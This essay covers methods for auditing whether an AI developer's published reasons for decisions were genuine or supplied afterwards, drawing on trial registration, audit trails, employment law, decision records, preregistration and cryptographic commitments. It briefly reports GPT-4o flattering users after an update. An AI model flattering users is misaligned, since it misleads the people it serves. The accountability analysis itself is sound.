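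Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome, such as a measuring device that turns out not to work. COMPare therefore looked for changes that the paper didn't declare, which it could find without knowing the researchers' motives. Corrections were harder to get. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

An AI auditor can check a developer's test results for selective reporting by comparing the test plan with the system card. If the plan lists five measures of a filter's performance and the card reports only the best one, the auditor can see that the developer left out the other four. This method rarely works for other kinds of reasons, because developers don't usually record in advance why they might, for example, delay a feature.

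American regulations require staff at drug manufacturers to document production steps "at the time of performance". In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, the FDA said that workers may not write data on a piece of paper and throw it away after copying the data into the permanent record. For electronic records, the regulations require an automatic audit trail, which logs the date and time of each entry, change and deletion without hiding what was there before. An inspector can use these records to notice if someone approved a batch of medicine before its test had finished.

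An AI developer could keep an audit trail for the document that explains its decisions. The trail would show when someone typed a reason and what the text was before, but not whether the writer believed the reason.

### Employment law: explanations that change

An employer who dismisses someone illegally will usually give a lawful reason. American courts therefore have a lot of experience judging whether a stated reason is a pretext, and two of the signs they look for would also help an AI auditor.

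One sign that a reason was supplied afterwards is that the explanation changes. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck and Co.* (2001), a national-origin discrimination case, an employer had given different justifications at different times for not hiring an applicant. A federal appeals court held that this was "in and of itself, probative of pretext". Another sign is that the employer doesn't apply the reason to everyone. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a company had refused to rehire a Black mechanic, citing his part in an illegal protest against it. The Supreme Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done comparably serious things.

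Neither sign is conclusive. An employer may add detail to a true explanation, or a manager and a personnel officer may each know only some of the reasons. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed juries to infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation but didn't require them to. An AI auditor has a slightly easier task, because it only has to show that the stated reason wasn't the real one, not that the real one was illegal.

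### A procedure for AI decisions

The auditor should start by building a timeline that shows, for each record, when the event happened, when someone wrote it down and when anyone last changed the file. These dates may differ by months. Code changes, calendar entries, invoices and letters from outside experts are particularly useful because people rarely create them with an audit in mind.

Next, the auditor should find the point at which the decision became hard to reverse. This is often earlier than the formal approval, since a company may already have announced a launch, signed a contract or moved its engineers to other work. According to the Washington Post's sources, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party for GPT-4o before the safety tests began. A reason that first appears after the decision became hard to reverse could have confirmed it but is unlikely to have led to it.

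The auditor can then trace the stated reason through the drafts of the system card to find out who added it, when, and whether it replaced a different one. The auditor should also look for the options the team rejected and any evidence against the choice. A team that was really choosing between options will usually have left a record of the others, such as a cost estimate or a test of an alternative.

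The auditor should then interview each person alone, before they see the collected documents. Otherwise they may repeat the published explanation or one another's. Questions such as "What was happening when you made the choice?" and "What would have changed your mind?" are better than "Was safety the reason?". In Petitmengin and colleagues' version of the switched-photograph experiment, careful questioning about the details helped people notice most of the switches. The auditor should also keep what people say separate from what older records show. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) distinguishes pre-existing internal documents from written answers and staff interviews.

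The auditor should check whether the company applied the same reason to similar decisions. If it delayed one feature because of a test result but released another with a worse result, the test may not have mattered much.

### A worked case

Suppose the company with the chatbot releases a new version on 15 October. The system card says, "Web browsing is unavailable in this release because our tests showed that it made the model more useful for cyberattacks." An auditor collects the following records.

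| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| 2 September | The launch plan leaves out browsing because a search provider hasn't signed its contract |
| 9 September | The engineers working on browsing move to another project |
| 16–23 September | Testers find that the model completes 31 of 100 hacking tasks with browsing and 24 without it |
| 30 September | The first draft of the system card says browsing is unavailable and gives no reason |
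| 8 October | A communications manager asks for a reason, and the head of safety adds the test result |
| 15 October | The company releases the model and the card |

The engineers estimate that they would have needed a month to finish the browsing feature. After they moved to other work on 9 September, the company could have put the feature back into the October release only by recalling them within about a week. The tests ended on 23 September, which was too late. Based on these records, the test result looks like a reason supplied after the decision.

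But each of the auditor's findings could have an innocent explanation.

| Finding | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The tests came after the plan | A smaller trial in August had already caused concern | Search the test logs and messages from August |
| The first draft gives no reason | The writer was leaving all the explanations until later | See whether other decisions in that draft have reasons |
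| The product manager cites the contract and the head of safety cites the tests | Both objections existed, and either would have been enough | Find out who had the power to keep browsing out |
| In June the company released file uploads, which had raised the score from 20 to 33 | A new filter blocked most hacking requests that used uploaded files | Read the filter's test results and their dates |

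Suppose the auditor finds no August trial, and the first draft explains most of the other decisions. The filter for uploaded files did work, so the auditor learns nothing from the comparison with the June release. The head of safety also shows the auditor a message dated 24 September, telling the launch manager to keep browsing out of the next update even if the provider signed.

The auditor can conclude that the missing contract kept browsing out of the October release, so the word "because" in the system card is wrong. The test result may well be why browsing stays out of the next update. The head of safety had argued for that position two weeks earlier, so she probably believed what she wrote. Her sentence is therefore a post hoc rationalization, and there is little evidence that it was a pretext. The company could correct the sentence by writing that browsing wasn't ready and that later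 tests gave it another reason to wait.

The auditor might also notice that the difference between 24 and 31 tasks could easily be due to chance. This weakens the case for the decision, but it barely helps the auditor tell whether the head of safety acted on the result, because people can act on weak evidence.

### How much a warning sign proves

Honest companies' records will often look suspicious, because people forget to write things down. Suppose that 20 of every 100 stated reasons are rationalizations, and that an auditor flags every reason that doesn't appear in a record from before the decision. Suppose also that 80% of the rationalizations are missing from those records, as are 40% of the genuine reasons, which the team discussed without recording. The auditor would then flag 16 rationalizations and 32 genuine reasons, so two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

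More signs help, as long as they are independent. Suppose the company also failed to apply the reason to similar cases, and that this happens with 60% of rationalizations and 20% of genuine reasons. About 10 rationalizations and 6 genuine reasons would show both signs, so an auditor who called them all rationalizations would be right about 60% of the time. If drafts also show that the stated reason replaced a different one, which might happen with 50% of rationalizations but only 5% of genuine reasons, the auditor would be right about 94% of the time when all three signs are present.

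I made up these percentages to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers.

The signs are also unlikely to be fully independent. Poor record-keeping alone could explain why a team has no early memo, no list of rejected options and no dated drafts, so an auditor who counted these as three separate warnings would be far too confident. It is safer to give more weight to evidence for a different reason, such as the unsigned contract, than to missing records.

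### What auditors have done at AI companies

In an early proposal, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues described an audit that a developer's own staff would carry out while the system was still under development. The auditors define the scope, map the people and systems involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on the results. Each stage produces documents that together form the audit report. These auditors could see a decision while it was still open instead of reconstructing it from a finished system card, but they would work for the company whose reasons they were checking.

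Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to do the auditing, and distinguish four levels of assurance. The lowest is a review of one system that typically lasts a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors at this level take most of what the company tells them at face value and can't detect gaps between its documents and its practice, so they would probably have accepted the sentence about browsing.

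At the next level, an audit lasts months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors read decision records and release checklists, and interview staff in several departments about how they make decisions in practice. The auditors could probably catch the mistake about browsing if they examined that decision, but they could still miss a long-running effort to conceal something. At the third level, auditors would follow major decisions as the company made them and have continuous access to relevant internal messages. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level would be very difficult to achieve and the fourth, which is meant to detect even determined deception, was not yet feasible.

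The most informative practical example is METR's (2026) review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR published one review of the report as it stood on 27 April 2026 and another that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. It found that even with those changes, the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Publishing both reviews lets readers see which arguments Anthropic had before the criticism and which it added in response, a distinction that most companies' documents don't show.

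METR's review of the August report compared a public text with a private one, which is another of the methods above. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number mattered because Anthropic had set its higher threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

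According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought that describing it as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as below two. In its review, METR said only that it was plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out a doubt that was directly relevant to the threshold. The omission may have been innocent, since people often drop qualifications when they shorten a text. To find out why it happened, METR would have needed to see the drafts of the public version and interview whoever removed the sentence. METR was reviewing the level of risk and didn't try to establish anyone's motives.

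### Access and the right to publish

Outsiders can use an auditor's findings only if the auditor can publish them. METR's terms have varied a lot, even within a few months. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before it appeared in the system card, and METR approved the final text.

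*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a veto could still discourage reviewers from raising a point they expect to lose.

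In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) introduced a different arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It involves outsiders because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, some of which would help malicious users or competitors.

METR had access to internal data and staff for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The data included forecasts of a future model's results, according to a description quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If such forecasts are dated, they could help an auditor establish when Anthropic began to expect the acceleration it declared in November.

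Readers of the assessment can't check most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

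These terms would be more of a problem in an audit of reasons. A company's actual reason for a decision may be a competitor's launch date or the price of a contract, which it could plausibly call confidential. The auditor might then be able to report only that the published reason was incomplete, not what was missing. That would still be useful, provided the company couldn't redact that finding too.

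OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The scope matters as much as the redactions, because an assessor hired to test a model for dangerous capabilities may have no right to read the messages in which managers discussed the model's release date.

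### Vague reasons and missing records

Some reasons are too vague to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Their reasons often can't be cleanly verified or falsified either. If the system card had said that the company left out browsing "to balance safety and usefulness", the auditor could have collected the same records without finding anything to contradict it. The auditor's best response is to ask the company for a more specific reason before the investigation begins and write down the answer. If the company later changes its answer, the auditor can investigate the shifting explanation.

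Records that only the company controls are a more serious limitation. Brandes cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that such records can't establish that nothing is missing. An audit trail may prove that nobody altered a file, but it won't show a conversation that nobody recorded. Staff can also evade record-keeping, as some respondents to Chappidi and colleagues' survey described. A cryptographic timestamp can prove that a file existed by a certain date, but it wouldn't help with a memo that its author wrote early to mislead.

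Auditors can reduce this problem by looking for records that other people hold. In the browsing case, the search provider would have its own record of when it signed the contract. In the filter case, the biosecurity experts could show that they sent their advice in April, a month after the team chose its threshold. But many decisions involve nobody outside the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This gives the company an incentive to hand over the documents it has. It would be unfair to draw the same inference when no document was written, since small or hurried teams often decide things in conversation. An auditor who finds no record from the time of the decision should report being unable to verify the stated reason, without implying that it was false.

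## What kinds of record make later rationalization harder?

Engineers, researchers and cryptographers have devised several kinds of record that would help an auditor check a company's stated reasons. Most of them fix something early, such as the list of options or the date of a text, so that nobody can choose it later to suit the outcome. They can't establish what the decision-makers were thinking.

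### Decision records

Many software teams keep architecture decision records, a format that Michael Nygard introduced in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Nygard worried that newcomers who don't know why a team made a choice can only accept or change it blindly. So the team writes a page or two about each significant decision, covering the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. The team numbers the records in order and never reuses a number. If it reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

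In the filter example, the team might write record 14 on 1 March with the status "proposed" and change the status to "accepted" on 3 March. If the team retrains the filter in August and returns to 0.6, record 22 replaces record 14, but both stay on file. A press officer who later wrote that the release date had never affected the filter would have to explain record 14.

Nygard's format has no separate section for the options the team rejected or for who decided, and the team chooses which facts belong in the context. The team normally stores the records alongside its code, in software that tracks every edit, but the company controls that software and can rewrite the history or enter a false date.

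Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes a stricter format that records the options, the recommendation and who made it, the rationale, the level of confidence and a "falsifier". The falsifier is the evidence or change of circumstances that would reverse the recommendation. For the filter, it might be "If the release moves back by two months, we will retrain and keep 0.6." The team would then have stated in advance what it would do without the deadline. If the release slipped to July for some other reason and the company still didn't retrain, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the deadline had mattered.

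Lumbroso gives an example from a public tool that frees disk space on the computers that test code for GitHub users. A draft record recommended turning one setting off by default, but a collaborator checked the code and found that the setting had been off since 2022. Lumbroso, who maintains the tool, withdrew the recommendation but left the mistake in the record. Lumbroso doesn't claim that the format caused anyone to catch the mistake. But people usually omit such mistakes from polished accounts written later, so keeping this one makes the record more credible.

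### Records for models that keep changing

The eight questions in *Learning by Design* cover the model's purpose, its data and architecture, and how its developers will test it. The answers commit developers to expectations that other people can check. Enni and Assent mention the assumption that a common type of image-recognition network learns to recognise shapes. Experiments later showed that such networks relied heavily on texture. A developer who had written down that the network would learn shapes couldn't easily claim afterwards to have expected it to rely on texture.

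Enni and Assent's worked example also shows a limit of their method. It describes a fictitious system modelled on AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, and they openly made up the reasons for each choice. These reasons are as convincing as real ones would be, so a well-completed form doesn't show that its answers came from the designers. Enni and Assent also encourage developers to refine their answers as they work, but don't ask them to keep the earlier versions.

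A chatbot that learns from its users needs a record that continues after release. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers revisit on a schedule and after events they have specified. In it, they describe what they are training the system to maximise and why, and which other measures they will watch. They also keep a changelog of what motivated each update. If OpenAI had kept such a report for GPT-4o, it would have had to explain in April 2025 why it was adding users' thumbs-up ratings to the training signal. Its staff could then have compared that explanation with the model's flattery after the update.

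Gilbert and colleagues want these reports to "dissolve the distinction between ex-ante specification and ex-post evaluation". This makes sense for a system under constant revision, because the results from one version inform the design of the next. But someone investigating a particular update needs that distinction, so the developer has to date each entry and preserve the old text. Their main example, a report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, is largely a reconstruction from published material, made with help from the chatbot's designers.

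In *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), a team issues a card each time it runs and scores a version of its system, even if it abandons that version. Each card records the model, the prompt, the scoring criteria, the results, the decision and the reasons for each choice. A reader can then see how many versions the team tried before the one it released.

The cards also have fields for minimum scores, which the team should set before it sees the results. Komarla and Szymanski didn't do this in their own example, a system that drafts reports for defence lawyers on racial disparities in sentencing. An AI judge gave the system's second version an average of 0.92 out of 1, and human experts gave it 0.88. The card records that they had set no minimum for individual criteria and that they decided to keep improving the system. They add that with a minimum of 0.8 on every criterion, the system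 would have failed two of the nine. But they chose 0.8 after seeing the scores, which the field is meant to prevent.

A team can still get around the cards by trying ten prompts informally and issuing a card only for the best.

### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. The practice spread in psychology after a large project repeated published experiments in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Some journals now offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before there are any results.

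According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if a fixed plan stops people from choosing their best result, but it isn't proof, because researchers may preregister different kinds of questions from the ones they study without a plan.

Brandes cites a study by Mathieu and colleagues that compared medical trials with their registrations. In 31% of the adequately registered trials, the main outcome in the published paper didn't match the registered one. The COMPare project's figure was much higher, but it also counted other outcomes that papers had dropped or added. Registration evidently doesn't stop researchers from changing their plans, but it lets others discover the changes if somebody compares the paper with the registration.

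Vaccaro wants researchers to preregister experiments on AI agents, because trying another version of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported that language models show strong anchoring, none at all, or the reverse. Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers specify the exact model, its settings, the full prompts, the main outcome and the rules for discarding answers before they run the experiment.

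Horton and colleagues objected that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because a researcher could run it many times in private and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make a fixed plan more necessary, and the template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Vaccaro admits dishonest researchers can lie about this.

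*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a solution that relies less on researchers' honesty. Researchers preregister an experiment and then run it on the first suitable model that a company releases afterwards. They can't have tuned their prompts to that model because it didn't exist when they preregistered.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they took to be none. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next about 73% of the time. They also preregistered a test of the method itself. Of seven set-ups that had produced false findings on the previous model, only one did so on the first eligible model released afterwards. The sample is small, but the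 result fits the larger test.

A developer could make it harder to rationalize a release decision later by choosing its tests and pass marks before it finishes training the model, when nobody knows the final scores. The if-then commitments in safety frameworks already do some of this, as long as the developer doesn't revise them before the release.

AI evaluators have begun to use preregistration or ask for it:

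- *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. At a minimum, developers must state what results could have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they preregistered that interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, a developer could earn full credit by admitting that it hadn't.
- *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the people who built an evaluation preregistered its design before they built it.
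- *Aegix Pulse* (2026) tests an AI writing system that its developers were still improving. They fixed the test data and scoring rules, limited how many changes they could make and kept every failed attempt.
- *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, lists its departures from its plan. The plan has a date earlier than the paper's, which doesn't by itself show that the plan came before the data.

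### Sealing a memo

A company may not want to publish its reasons before a release, because competitors would learn the release date. With a cryptographic commitment, it can fix the text in advance and reveal it later.

The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts that produce the same string.

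1. On 1 March, the company writes its memo, *m*, and generates a long random value, *r*.
2. It joins them and computes the hash, *c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means "followed by".
3. It publishes *c* somewhere with a date it can't alter, such as a newspaper.
4. In May, it reveals *r* and *m*. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches *c*.

The random value stops people from confirming a guess about what the memo says. Without it, a competitor who suspected that the memo read "Use 0.3, no time to retrain" could hash that sentence and compare the result with *c*. With 256 random bits, the competitor would have to guess those too. The company also can't feasibly substitute a different memo later, since finding two different texts with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by brute force.

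If the hashes match, the memo existed by 1 March. A match doesn't show that anyone on the team read the memo, that the decision was still open, or that its stated reason influenced the choice. The team leader who wanted a strict filter for publicity could seal her misleading memo just as easily as an honest one.

The date also has to come from someone other than the record's authors. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) includes the hash of a preregistration that its authors say they froze at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026. They acknowledge that only their private repository records this time. Readers can use the hash to check a copy of the plan, but they have to trust the authors about its date.

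A company can defeat this method by sealing several memos and later opening only one. For example, it could publish hashes of three memos on 1 March, one attributing the threshold to missed requests, one to expert advice and one to users' wishes. In May it could open whichever memo looks best, much as a developer might measure a filter in five ways and report only the best result. Outsiders couldn't tell that the other two hashes concerned the same decision, because hashes are just strings of characters.

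To prevent it, the company needs a single public log in which it numbers every entry.

| Entry | Published | Contents revealed in May |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 March | Not revealed |
| 42 | 1 March | "0.6 misses too many harmful requests, and there is no time to retrain" |
| 43 | 1 March | Not revealed |

If a company seals its memos in a numbered log and opens only entry 42, readers can ask about entries 41 and 43. The company should have to open every entry by a set date, or at least show the unopened ones to an auditor. Each entry should also include the hash of the previous one, so that inserting or removing an entry changes every later hash and anyone who has copied those hashes can detect it. Readers should ignore any memo sealed outside the log, because otherwise the company could keep spare memos elsewhere.

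Even then, the company could put all three reasons in one memo and later quote only the best. Requiring the author to commit to what would change the decision would help. The log also can't show a decision that nobody entered.

### What software can check

Companies could use software to check thousands of decision records, but it would miss most of the defects that matter here. Brandes tested this by altering three made-up records to produce 164 versions with one defect each. He ran them through schema validation, which checks that a record has the required fields in the right format.

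| Defect | Altered records | Caught by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| Required field deleted | 51 | 51 |
| Answer left blank | 60 | 0 |
| Field needed for that type of decision deleted | 23 | 0 |
| Parts of the record contradict one another | 30 | 0 |

Brandes wrote three further checks that caught the remaining 113. He also designed the defects, so the result illustrates what software can detect but doesn't estimate how often it would catch real mistakes. One of his checks helps against late reasons by flagging any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. But it relies on the dates in the record, which anyone inventing a reason can also make up. The false record in which Brandes had turned a dissent into agreement passed all four checks.

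Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content or accounts, as EU law requires. In 18 of them, the text didn't explain why the item broke the rule. This count is approximate, because a language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades. One platform had entered "VIDE", which is French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another stated that it had copied a date from elsewhere so that it could upload the form. These two entries are good evidence that a required field doesn't guarantee an answer.

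### Logging what an AI agent assumed

An AI agent writing code makes many choices that nobody asked for. In an example from *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026), a model asked for a login system scrambles the passwords with MD5, an outdated and insecure method, and stores users' sessions only in temporary memory. The request mentioned neither. Wu's tool lists such assumptions, links each one to the relevant code and lets the programmer change it.

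Wu tested the tool on 180 programming tasks against a reference list of 676 assumptions. An AI model wrote the list, and people checked only the part covering 30 of the tasks. The tool's best combination of models scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means finding every assumption and inventing none. Under a stricter test, in which the tool had to identify the same design decision as the list, the best score was 0.66. In one case, the tool reported that login tokens expired after an hour, although the code contained no expiry rule.

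A log like this establishes what the agent chose, which a programmer can check against the code, but not why the agent chose it. The tool identifies assumptions by reading finished code, so the alternatives it lists may have played no part in the agent's choice. Wu leaves open why a model makes a particular assumption.

Lumbroso proposes testing a recorded reason by having the AI agent make the same decision again. Suppose an agent sets the filter's threshold to 0.3 and records that it did so because 0.6 missed six requests in a hundred. A tester then gives the same model the original instructions, but with test results showing only one miss. If it still chooses 0.3, the recorded reason is doubtful. The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the chatbot's window, to see whether the choice varies anyway.

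The tester needs the same model version and background information, and should repeat each run several times. A successful test shows only that the record predicts the agent's choices, though no one can establish even that about a manager's memo.

### Costs and replies

People who know others will read a record may write it to please them. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". An engineer who expects to see a decision record again at a performance review has a good reason to make it flattering. Companies could reduce this by keeping the records out of performance reviews. They should also log objections before the decision becomes final. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an objection logged afterwards shows only that someone heard it, not that it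 could have changed the decision.

Candid records also create legal and commercial risks. Sixteen percent of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents said their organisation had to record information it would rather not, and one worried that a leak "could help our competitors". If the chatbot helped someone make a weapon, the victims' lawyers would want the memo recording that there was no time to retrain the filter. Sealing the memo might not protect the company, because a court could order the company to hand it over.

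The same memo would also show that the team noticed the problem and chose a stricter threshold because of it. A company with no records would have to rely on its employees' memories. This is a good argument for keeping records if a company usually decides carefully, but a careless company may well be legally safer without them. Legislators could keep such records out of lawsuits to encourage candour, but this would deprive injured people of evidence.

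Writing a plan down early may also commit people to a bad one. Vaccaro concedes that strict preregistration can force researchers to report analyses they have come to regard as inferior. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who have committed to an opinion tend to defend it. But researchers may depart from a preregistered plan if they disclose and explain the change. They can also register a plan in stages, with rules for what to do after each result. A developer can keep similar flexibility by listing the options before recommending one, and by writing a new record that supersedes the old one when it learns something new.

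The last drawback is the time these records take. *Who Can Say No?* argues that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges all sign records and that "None of them is slower for it". That can't be strictly true, since a checklist takes time to read, but the delay may be small compared with the harm a mistake would do. The researcher who wrote 600-word model cards for Hugging Face needed about 40 minutes for each. *Architecture Decision Record* recommends keeping a decision record to about a page, which might take a similar time to write if the author already knows the reasons.

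Most decisions don't need a record. Brandes recommends one only when the matter was unsettled and people who weren't involved will rely on the result. The choice of the filter's threshold meets both conditions, because the team had a serious alternative and the result affects the public.
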